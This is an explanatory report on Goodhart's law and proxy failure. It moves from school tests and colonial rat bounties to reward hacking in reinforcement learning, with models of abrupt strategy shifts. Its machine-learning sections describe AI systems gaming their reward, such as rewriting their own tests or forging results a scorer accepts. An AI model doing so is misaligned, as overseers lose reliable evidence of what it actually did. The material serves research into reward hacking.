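# Proxy optimisation and sudden shifts of strategy

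## What are proxies, and in what ways do they fail?

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they want. Exam results stand in for learning, and hours of viewing stand in for how much people enjoy a video site. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied what happens when people, animals or machines are under pressure to raise a proxy. They have often found that the proxy can rise while what it stands for stays the same or gets worse.

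Suppose an education authority wants pupils to learn mathematics. It cannot observe learning directly, so it sets a test every summer. Schools whose average rises get extra money, and schools whose average falls risk closure. Learning is the *goal*, which is what the overseer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The test average is the proxy. The money and the threat create *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard the system has to push to raise the proxy and how able it is to do so. Resourceful staff can put more pressure on the average than beginners offered the same bonus.

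The teachers can raise the average by teaching the syllabus well, drilling the question types that come up every year, or staying behind after the test to change wrong answers on the answer sheets. Each of these is a *strategy*, an overall way of raising the proxy. Changing the answers is *gaming*, because it raises the proxy without serving the goal. It is also fraud, because it falsifies a record. An authority that looks only at the averages when it decides which schools to trust, reward or correct is practising *proxy-based oversight*. It cannot tell from the averages which strategy a school has used.

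It would do better with a *held-out measure*, a measure of the goal that isn't used to reward the school, such as a different test for a random sample of pupils. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, report such a comparison from English hospitals in the 2000s, which had a target for emergency department waiting times. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% reported a wait that short. Patients can misremember, but a gap of 21 percentage points is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

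John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that an overseer usually has to reward a proxy because it can't reward the goal itself. In their account, it can act only on what it can observe, and it can't foresee every consequence of what it rewards. To choose consistently between options, it also has to rank them, which in practice means combining everything it cares about into one scale. Time and money are limited too. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that a standardised test has a limited number of questions, so it can only sample what pupils know. Convenience also affects which proxy is used. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score for scientists computed from citation counts, which its inventor chose largely because the data were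 available.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for a monetary aggregate, which is one of several measures of the money in an economy. Each bank picked the aggregate that had had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust would explain some of that, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

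At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. His conference paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes Britain's experience with its new monetary system of 1971 as "troublesome and at times unhappy". He never meant the remark as a theory, and in his later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation.

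In this original sense, Goodhart's law is about forecasting relationships. Suppose a quantity predicts inflation well. When the central bank starts to use it to guide policy, banks and borrowers change their behaviour and the prediction fails, even if nobody cheats. Goodhart adds that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it.

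The most quoted version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the audit of British universities. *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) contained nearly the same sentence a year earlier. Both versions extend the law from economic statistics to measures of people, who know about the measure and care how they score, as in the school example.

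Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). One of Campbell's own examples was school tests. He thought that they could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that when the scores became the purpose of the teaching, the tests lost this value and the teaching suffered too.

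John and colleagues prefer the term *proxy failure* to strong words like "collapse" and "ceases". They use it for any divergence between proxy and goal, often a partial one. Their examples come from many fields and include body counts as a measure of success in the Vietnam War, clicks on social media, publication counts in science, and the plumage by which peahens choose a mate. In their account, a pressure towards failure arises whenever something rewards or selects agents by the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy that are partly independent of the goal.

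A proxy can fail without any intention to cheat. In addiction, for example, a drug directly raises the dopamine signal, which is one of the brain's proxies for the value of an action.

Proxies do not always fail, even when there is pressure towards failure. Some have a causal tie to the goal that an agent cannot fake, as biologists assume for certain animal signals. In other cases, everybody inflates the proxy together and it still ranks them correctly. John and colleagues also argue that greater complexity makes the best way to raise the proxy less likely to be the best way to serve the goal, but they concede that this step in their argument has not been rigorously tested. Their paper is best read as describing a well-documented pattern and offering a plausible mechanism for it.

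### Overstatement, effort drift and strategy shift

People use Goodhart's law for at least three different troubles, and the school can suffer from all of them.

One is *overstatement* of the best candidates. A school's average reflects what its pupils know plus some luck, such as an easy paper or a healthy week. In the simplest model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise. The school at the top of a long list probably had both good pupils and good luck, so its score overstates its pupils' knowledge. If knowledge and luck are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points, knowledge accounts for 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the variance in scores. A school that scores 20 points above the mean is then, on average, only 16 points above it in knowledge. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the authority should still choose the top school, as Scott Garrabrant explains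 in his blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*. But it should expect the pupils to know a little less than the score suggests, and a second test with independent luck would show how much less.

*Effort drift* begins when the school responds to the incentive. John and colleagues show it in a causal diagram. Some activities raise only the goal (a long project on a topic outside the test), some raise both goal and proxy (good lessons on fractions), and some raise only the proxy (practice at guessing on multiple-choice questions). The authority sets its target hoping for more good lessons. It gets some, but the target also pulls time towards guessing practice, which often takes less effort, and possibly away from projects. Similarly, Thomas and Uminsky report that some of the English hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff for the emergency room. This presumably got emergency patients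 seen faster, but it left other patients worse off.

The remaining failure is a *strategy shift*, a change from a strategy that serves the goal to one that raises the proxy without serving it. John and colleagues take their main example from Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid rat catchers for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the rat population underground did not seem to shrink. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead paid one cent per tail and opened the scheme to all residents, who brought in thousands of tails. Then rats without tails began to appear in the streets, possibly because somebody had released them to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released their now-worthless rats and the rat population surged.

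The officials could not tell a farmed rat's tail from a sewer rat's. Catching rats and breeding them both raised the count, and breeding did so more efficiently, so a rising count was no evidence of which one people were doing. Effort drift differs from this in degree and, at the extreme, in kind. A school that drills past papers still teaches some mathematics, though the more it drills, the less learning comes with each extra mark. Once the staff correct the answer sheets, the average can rise even if the pupils have learned nothing. Some cases, such as drilling this year's actual questions, fall in between, and a system can arrive at fraud by small steps.

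The rest of this report is about the strategy shift, which can happen gradually or suddenly, depending on how the payoffs of the rival strategies change as pressure grows.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants

Much of the writing on AI safety uses a different division, which Garrabrant proposed in his post and then developed with David Manheim. It sorts cases by which of four mechanisms separates the proxy from the goal. The post illustrates each mechanism with a basketball example.

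| Variant | How proxy and goal come apart | Basketball example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high proxy value also means choosing a large error | Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who was 6′3″ |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values occur in unusual conditions, where the ordinary relationship no longer holds | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
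| Causal | Someone intervenes on the proxy by a route that does not affect the goal | A person who wants to be taller sees that tall people play well, and takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Another agent, with a different goal, exploits the choice of proxy | A hopeful professional lies about his height |

Regressional Goodhart is another name for overstatement. The other three do not match as closely. Effort drift and strategy shift both usually count as adversarial, because the school has its own interests and responds to the authority's measure. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for the case where the overseer itself creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story, which they treat as doubtful history, that a bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The label also depends on who acts. A teacher who changes grades commits causal Goodhart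 if the teacher relies on those grades, and adversarial Goodhart if the teacher is working under somebody else's target.

Of the formal models in the paper, the nearest to a sudden switch is a subtype of extremal Goodhart, "change in regime":

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a.

Up to the threshold a, the proxy differs from the goal by a constant x, and above it by a different constant y. If x = 0, y = −30 and a = 90, a school with an average score of 90 has 90 points' worth of knowledge, but a school with an average of 91 has only 61. No amount of data from below the threshold would reveal the drop. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for.

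A strategy shift can leave the same kind of break in the data, but an agent's choice causes it. A gauge's maker can find its threshold in a wind tunnel, whereas a school's threshold for cheating depends on the size of the bonus, the chance of getting caught and what the staff have learned to do, and can change from year to year.

### Terms from machine learning

The school's test becomes a target because the authority decides to make it one. In machine learning, the measure is the target from the start because, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, training a deep-learning model consists of optimising a measure.

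In *reinforcement learning*, a system attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool use. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers read it for clues to the model's strategy, although a model can write plausible reasoning that played no part in its answer.

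The reward can come from a program, such as a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. For qualities that no program can check, developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. Both kinds of reward are proxies. *Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system games the score that developers use to train or test it.

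The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty as one of compression, meaning that a scorer maps many different behaviours to the same number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may therefore earn equal reward. The survey's examples range from padding an answer, because evaluators tend to like long answers, to rewriting the tests.

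The last term is *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far training has moved a policy from where it started. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained policy, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the original model. If training has changed nothing, the result is zero. If the original model chose each of two answers half the time and the trained one picks the first 90% of the time, the result is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

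Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward. In the standard set-up that Wang and colleagues describe, training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original model. Researchers also use the divergence as a rough measure of how much optimisation pressure a model has undergone. However, it measures only how far the policy has moved from the original model, and that distance can be the same whether the policy has learned to solve problems or to fake the solutions.

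## Why can steady pressure cause a sudden switch?

A system that always uses the best strategy for raising its score can switch strategies abruptly, even if the pressure on it grows smoothly and the score never jumps. A model with only two strategies is enough to show how this happens.

### A two-strategy model

Let *a* be a system's ability, one part of optimisation pressure. Honest work scores 50 + 4a and is worth what it scores. Gaming scores 20 + 10a but is worth 5, however high the score. A beginner with a = 0 scores 50 by honest work and only 20 by gaming, because a convincing fake takes skill. Each unit of ability adds 10 points to gaming and only 4 to honest work, so the two scores become equal when 50 + 4a = 20 + 10a, which gives a = 5 and a score of 70.

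Suppose the system always picks whichever strategy scores higher.

| Ability | Honest score | Gaming score | Strategy used | Best score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62 | 50 | Honest | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 66 | 60 | Honest | 66 | 66 |
| 4.9 | 69.6 | 69 | Honest | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| 5.1 | 70.4 | 71 | Gaming | 71 | 5 |
| 6 | 74 | 80 | Gaming | 80 | 5 |

Between abilities of 4.9 and 5.1, the best score rises from 69.6 to 71 while the true value falls from 69.6 to 5.

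The best attainable score is the larger of two scores, the best from honest work and the best from gaming. Both change smoothly and are equal when one overtakes the other, so the best attainable score changes without a jump. The best strategy switches abruptly at that point because the model allows only honest work or gaming. The true value depends on the strategy, so it jumps too.

The only change in the proxy score is its slope, which rises from 4 points per unit of ability to 10. The slope has to get steeper at a switch like this because gaming can overtake honest work only if its score grows faster with ability. To an overseer watching the score, this looks like faster progress.

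The size of the fall is the difference between what honest work and gaming are worth at the point where the scorer rates them equally. Here that is 70 − 5 = 65 points. If gaming were worth 60, the fall would be only 10 points.

Tests on weaker systems would not have revealed the problem, because below an ability of 5 the system doesn't game the scorer and the proxy equals the goal exactly. An overseer with years of such records would have excellent evidence that the score can be trusted. Deliberately having the system game the scorer at abilities of 3 and 4 would have produced the scores in the gaming column, 50 and 60, and the overseer could have used them to work out where the lines would cross.

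Pressure can also come from incentives. Suppose that changing the answer sheets would add 10 points to a school's average, and that the staff regard the risk of getting caught as equivalent to losing £20,000. Cheating is worth the risk only if the bonus is more than £2,000 a point, because only then does it bring in more than £20,000. If the authority raises the bonus by £100 a year, there will be no cheating until the bonus passes £2,000, and then the staff will start to cheat, even though their skills and scruples haven't changed.

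A sudden switch has three possible causes: one strategy's payoff overtakes another's, a new option becomes available, or learning amplifies a behaviour that used to be rare. The first does not always produce a sudden switch.

### When the change is gradual

The system in the model commits entirely to one strategy, and letting it divide its time does not by itself change this. If it spends a share s of its time on honest work and its score is the weighted average of the two strategies' scores, then every extra hour of honest work raises the score when a is below 5, and every extra hour of gaming raises it when a is above 5, so the system still spends all its time on one strategy.

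The jump disappears if each strategy has diminishing returns of its own. Suppose the score is

(50 + 4a)√s + (20 + 10a)√(1 − s),

so that the first hours spent on either strategy count for the most. If H and G are the two full scores, 50 + 4a and 20 + 10a, the best share of honest work is H²/(H² + G²). That is 86% at a = 0, 50.4% at a = 4.9, 49.6% at a = 5.1 and 36% at a = 10. Nothing much happens at the crossing, and the result is effort drift.

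A penalty for changing behaviour also smooths the switch. Suppose the penalty is the standard KL penalty with weight β, and honest work and gaming are the only two possible answers. The *log-odds* of gaming are the natural logarithm of the probability of gaming divided by the probability of not gaming. In the policy that maximises the penalised reward, these log-odds equal the original model's log-odds plus the score gap divided by β.

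If the original model gamed half the time and β = 1, the rate of gaming rises from 35% at a = 4.9 to 65% at a = 5.1. With β = 0.1, it rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, which is effectively a jump. The penalty can also delay the switch. If the original model gamed once in 100,000 attempts and β = 1, the rate does not reach 50% until the gap is 11.5 points, at an ability of about 6.9.

Averages can also hide jumps. If a thousand schools reach an ability of 5 in different years, the number of cheating schools climbs gradually, even though each school switched suddenly. A smooth curve for a group, or for one AI system averaged over many tasks, is therefore weak evidence that any single switch was gradual.

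Some failures involve no second strategy. John Wentworth discusses one kind in his post *Constructing Goodhart*. He uses the old story of Soviet factories that were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. In his simplified version, the value of the output depends on the number, size and strength of the nails. Extra machines affect only the number, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to buy. A smaller mould increases the number of nails but reduces their size. If the mould was far too large, shrinking it improves both the count and the value of the output.

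Wentworth expects harm from pushing the count because a real factory has usually made the improvements that have no downside, since nobody objects to them. It sits near a *Pareto frontier*, where it can improve on one measure only by getting worse on another. From there, making more nails must make their size or strength worse. The total value may still rise for a while if the factory had been making too few, overly perfect nails, but pushing past the best point lowers it. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, examine such a critical point mathematically.

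This is a slide along the frontier, not a jump, although a slide can end steeply. In an example from a reader's comment under the post, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x, and the possible points satisfy x² + y² = 2. The best point is x = y = 1, with a total of 2. Pushing x up to 1.2 reduces the total only to 1.95. At x = 1.4 the total is 1.6, and at the maximum x of about 1.414 it is 1.41, because the last 1% increase in x reduces y from 0.2 to 0. Someone who took only a few measurements could easily mistake this for a change of strategy.

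### A new option comes within reach

In the two-strategy model, gaming is always possible but at first unprofitable. In practice, people or AI systems sometimes can't game the measure at first because they lack the access or knowledge they need. Staff can't alter answer sheets until they get a key to the cupboard where the sheets are kept, and an AI system can't edit a test file that it doesn't know how to find.

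Suppose that gaming the proxy requires an ability of 7 and scores 90 as soon as it becomes possible. Just below that threshold, the system works honestly and scores 78, so its score jumps by 12 points when it switches. An overseer may notice the jump, but could treat it as either suspicious or a breakthrough. If gaming scores only slightly better than honest work, there is no noticeable jump.

A system may also find an option before it can use it well. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small language models that were free to rewrite the tests for their own code did so badly at first. They went back to solving the problems when rewriting the tests brought little reward, then started rewriting them again later, when they could do it successfully.

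### Learning amplifies a rare behaviour

A system that always picks the highest-scoring strategy switches to gaming the proxy as soon as gaming scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead makes high-scoring behaviour somewhat more likely at each step, so gaming can stay rare long after it becomes the highest-scoring strategy.

Suppose ability stays fixed at 5.1, where gaming scores 71 and honest work scores 70.4. Suppose also that the system initially games in 1 attempt out of 100,000, so the log-odds of gaming are about −11.5, and that each training step adds 0.1 to them. After n steps, the log-odds are −11.5 + 0.1n.

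| Step (approximate) | Rate of gaming | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 70.40 | 70.4 |
| 69 | 1% | 70.41 | 69.7 |
| 93 | 10% | 70.46 | 63.9 |
| 115 | 50% | 70.70 | 37.7 |
| 137 | 90% | 70.94 | 11.5 |
| 161 | 99% | 70.99 | 5.7 |

For the first 69 steps, almost nothing seems to happen. Over the next 68 steps, gaming rises from 1% to 90% of attempts, and most of the value disappears. The average score rises by about half a point over the whole run.

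The odds of gaming grow by about 10.5% at every step, including step 69. While gaming is rare, its rate therefore doubles roughly every seven steps, whether it is at 0.001% or 1%. People notice only the last few doublings. For example, the rate at step 46 is about 0.1%, so an overseer who read 100 random attempts would have a 90% chance of finding no gaming.

On this account, making the behaviour rarer at the start delays the switch only slightly. If the system initially gamed 1 attempt in a million, each stage would come just 23 steps later. Halving the speed at which the log-odds rise, for instance by halving the advantage of gaming, would double the wait. The same delay applies in reverse. If the system is working honestly only once in 100,000 attempts, and the developers then make honest work the higher-reward strategy by the same margin, it will need another 115 steps to be honest half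 the time.

The constant rise in log-odds comes from the *replicator* rule, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. In the version in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), each step multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This multiplies the ratio of two options' probabilities by the exponential of their payoff gap, so the log-odds rise by the gap itself. A rise of 0.1 per step means a gap of 0.1 in the algorithm's payoff units.

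Plain policy-gradient learning, the textbook form of reinforcement learning, gives a longer plateau and a sharper rise. A *softmax* policy stores a number, called a logit, for each option and turns the logits into probabilities. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, show that under the plain rule each logit changes at a rate proportional to the option's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. A rare option's logit therefore changes slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the same equation and notes that a modified method, natural gradient ascent, restores the replicator rule.

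With two options, the log-odds of gaming then rise at a rate of 2p(1 − p) times the payoff gap, where p is the probability of gaming. This rate is 25,000 times higher at p = 50% than at p = 0.001%. If gaming starts at 0.001%, about 99.9% of the time it takes to reach 50% passes before it reaches 1%, compared with 60% under the replicator rule. If the learning rate were set so that gaming again reached 50% at step 115, it would pass 1% only about an eighth of a step earlier. Under this rule, however, a behaviour that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to take over.

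Other options can prolong the plateau. Mei and Osband give an example with three options, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Their example is about learning speed in general, but we can read the options as gaming, honest work and failure. The policy first moves towards honest work, which starts out more common than gaming and has nearly the same reward. It then takes more than 7,000 iterations to switch from honest work to gaming. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports the original version of the experiment, in which swapping the two small starting probabilities brought the policy close to the best option within 100 iterations. A long and apparently stable period of honest work can therefore be a stage on the way to gaming, and its length can depend heavily on small differences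 at the start.

Mei and Osband present the plateau as a defect and propose a remedy that gives less weight to updates from rare options with low rewards. In the remedy's limiting form, their bound on the time needed to leave an inferior option grows only logarithmically with the best option's initial rarity. This is useful for discovering rare good solutions, but it would presumably speed up the discovery of rare hacks too, since the algorithm doesn't distinguish them from other under-used options with high rewards.

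The two-option arithmetic leaves out another cause of plateaus, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) describe in *Ray Interference*. A reinforcement learner produces its own training data, so it learns mostly from what it already does. When the same internal parameters serve several skills, the learner can acquire them one at a time, with a plateau before each.

Neither timetable is a forecast for a real training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 runs on coding problems and defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts hacked. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes reached onset later than one that hacked less. Onset also depended on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

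The simulator that Deng and colleagues built to predict onset suggests that the simple arithmetic leaves out two effects. The simulator still multiplies existing tendencies up or down, but it also allows for changes that do not depend on how common a behaviour already is, and it lets results on one problem affect behaviour on others. For example, a model that finds a hack on an easy problem may then use it on a hard problem where it had never tried it.

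### Local learners and planners

The table also assumes that each training step reflects the average effect of all possible attempts. In practice, training can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. If the system games once in 100,000 attempts and makes 1,000 attempts per step, gaming appears about once every 100 steps, and training cannot reinforce it until it first appears. The growth therefore starts at a random time, which may partly explain why identical training recipes give different results.

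A *local learner* improves by repeating what worked or by making small changes to what it already does, so it has to find a new strategy by chance. It can get stuck if the steps that lead to the new strategy score badly. For example, honest work may score 70.4 and a perfect forgery 71, while a half-finished forgery, with dates that don't match, scores 40. A learner that accepts only improvements will never get from honest work to the perfect forgery by way of the half-finished one.

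A *planner* works out the likely score of a strategy before trying it. If it understands how the scorer works, it can predict that a perfect forgery will score higher than honest work and produce one at its first attempt. Its choice doesn't depend on its past results or on the poor scores of strategies between honest work and perfect forgery. An overseer who reads enough of a local learner's attempts has some chance of catching the early, rare forgeries, but a planner may produce none before it switches.

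An essay by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, which Kaj_Sotala shared on the forum LessWrong (*nostalgebraist*, 2020), draws this distinction informally. It recommends strategies that reach whatever looks best by a "continuous traversal of the intervening territory" rather than by leaping straight to it. To show how one might defend this caution, the essay imagines Alice, who follows a careful rule of thumb, and Bob, who computes the best possible action according to his model of the world. Bob ends up with less money. His model may be accurate near situations he has seen but wrong about the distant one it ranks highest.

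The idea of traversal is appealing, but nobody in the discussion knows how to make it precise. One commenter, abramdemski, likes the image but says that he, like its author, doesn't know what it formally means. The two-strategy model also suggests that moving slowly helps only if somebody checks the goal along the way. A system guided only by its score would still switch strategies at an ability of 5, even if its ability rose from 4.9 to 5.1 in tiny steps.

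Language models involve both local learning and planning. The training algorithm is a local learner, because it reinforces rollouts that the model has already produced. But the model can plan within a single rollout, for example by reasoning about how a program will check its answer. Training may therefore amplify a rare habit of planning how to exploit the scorer, and that habit could then produce hacks that had never appeared in training.

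### Corner solutions in economics

Economists studied abrupt changes of effort well before machine learning made them more important. They call the best choice a *corner solution* when it lies at the edge of what is possible, so that some activity gets no effort. In the two-strategy model, all-honest effort and all-gaming effort are both corners.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider an employer who needs several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is the argument over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test.

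In their central model, the worker finds every task equally tiring and will do a certain amount without extra pay, because some work is pleasant. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary might be content to work 40 hours a week and not mind how they are divided. The school asks for 20 hours on basic skills and 20 on creative thinking, and the teacher does this. The school then adds a small bonus for test scores. An hour on basic skills now pays slightly more than an hour on creative thinking and is no more tiring, so the teacher moves all the creative-thinking hours to basic skills.

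This is a corner solution. Any positive bonus produces it, even a penny, and a larger bonus cannot reduce creative thinking any further. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home-improvement contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. In their model, if courtesy and attention to detail are essential and the customer can't measure them, the best contract pays a fixed fee, even to a builder who doesn't mind financial risk.

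The prediction of total neglect depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable. With other costs, the shift is partial. Let u and v be the hours above or below 20 that the teacher spends on basic skills and on creative thinking, and suppose that departing from the usual week has a personal cost of ½u² + ½v² + ½uv. A bonus of 3 per hour of basic skills then leads to 24 hours on basic skills and 18 on creative thinking, while a bonus of 6 leads to 28 and 16. If the last term has a minus sign, so that work on one task makes the other easier, the bonus of 3 raises creative thinking to 22 hours. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker rewards when the tasks compete for effort and stronger ones when they support each other.

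Most of this is effort drift, which reaches its extreme at the corner solution. The teacher who drops creative thinking still teaches basic skills. But the paper also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own performance rating.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, include cheating in their model and ask when any scoring rule could induce people to improve instead of gaming the measure. In their example, a student has a fixed amount of effort. The teacher sees marks for a test and for homework, but not how the student earned them. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark.

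Suppose that an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other mark only. Gaming then raises either mark faster than study does. But to gain as much on both marks as an hour of study provides, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. So the teacher can still get the student to do nothing but study by balancing the weights of the two marks. If each activity keeps adding points at the same rate, any weight between one-third and two-thirds on the test will achieve this. If the grade depended almost entirely on the test, cheating would be the student's best choice.

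As gaming gets easier, the range of suitable weights shrinks. When cheating and copying add 3.5 points an hour, the weight on the test must be between 43% and 57%. At 4 points, only an equal split works. Above 4, the student can replace an hour of study with less than an hour of gaming, keep both marks the same, and use the time left over to raise them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the student's best response then includes no study under any rule that rewards higher marks. With the best available weights, the student goes from studying all the time at 3.9 points to never studying at 4.1.

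Diminishing returns softened the jump earlier, but they don't in this model because they affect both strategies alike. The tenth extra mark on a test may be harder to get than the first, whether a student studies or cheats. The shift can be gradual only if each strategy has its own diminishing returns.

A more complicated grading formula won't help either, because Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if any rule that rewards higher marks can induce the behaviour the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too. Changing the set of measures does help. With only the test, the threshold for cheating would have been 2 points an hour, and the homework raised it to 4 because the student now had to fake two things. If the teacher adds a short interview in which only real study helps, no amount of cheating and copying can replace an hour of study, and with enough weight on the interview the student will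 study again. The proof assumes that the student knows all these rates and responds to them perfectly.

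## What do the mathematical results prove?

Several theorems describe when raising a proxy can harm the goal. They model a system in training, a budget divided among several good things, or a long list of candidates from which someone picks the highest scorers. In each model a single number, the *true reward* or *true value*, measures success at the goal exactly, although the overseer usually can't observe it. Few of the theorems show whether the harm is sudden.

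### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that are always safe to raise. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no change of policy that raises it can lower the true reward.

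"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1, but the robot earns one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. A plan that scores higher than another does so by at least one point, and the kitchen is worth only 1, so the higher-scoring plan is never worth less overall. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2.

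Almost all safe proxies become hackable once the robot can act at random. For example, the proxy that omits only the kitchen ranks a robot that cleans the attic one day in ten, and otherwise does nothing, above one that cleans only the kitchen every day. The first averages a proxy score of 0.1 a day and a true reward of 0.1, while the second has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy that is unhackable over the set of all randomised policies must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

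A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. On a map of policies by these frequencies, those with equal proxy scores therefore lie along straight, parallel lines. Policies with equal true reward lie along their own set of parallel lines. If the two sets run in different directions, there is always a step that raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

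Hacking requires only a small change in policy, so it isn't ruled out by considering only policies that already score near the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness. With a finite list of policies, a small enough change may not be available. Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. But a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and training can adjust these by tiny amounts, so the theorem about randomised policies is more relevant.

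That theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it also covers pairs of policies that differ only slightly in true reward, pairs that no training run would reach, and harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change but left the plates dirty would have a low proxy score and a high true reward, but the chance that training will miss this option is not a concern. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem also compares policies without describing any path between them, so it does not predict whether a fall in true reward would be sudden or gradual.

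### Why the goal can turn down during training

Karwowski and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and each corner is a policy that never acts at random. The proxy and the true reward are two directions in this space. Training moves the policy approximately in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

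In the interior of the solid, the policy moves in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can go no further that way, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. This direction may lower the true reward.

The same thing can happen in two dimensions, as in a walk across a field. Suppose the proxy points due north and the true reward points 60° east of north. Walking 10 metres north raises the proxy by 10 and the true reward by 10 × cos 60° = 5. The walker then meets a wall that runs 60° west of north and follows it for another 10 metres, which raises the proxy by 5 more and lowers the true reward by 5. The proxy has risen by 15 in total, and the true reward is back where it started.

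If the wall had run only 20° west of north, the true reward would have kept rising, by 1.7 over the 10 metres. It falls only if the turn leaves the walker heading more than 90° away from the direction of the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases along such a path, so later walls tend to force sharper turns, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

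In this model, the true reward rises steadily, then abruptly changes direction and falls steadily, without any jump in its value. A small change in the proxy can have a larger effect. If the change tilts the proxy's direction past a critical angle, training ends at a different corner of the solid, which may be a completely different policy.

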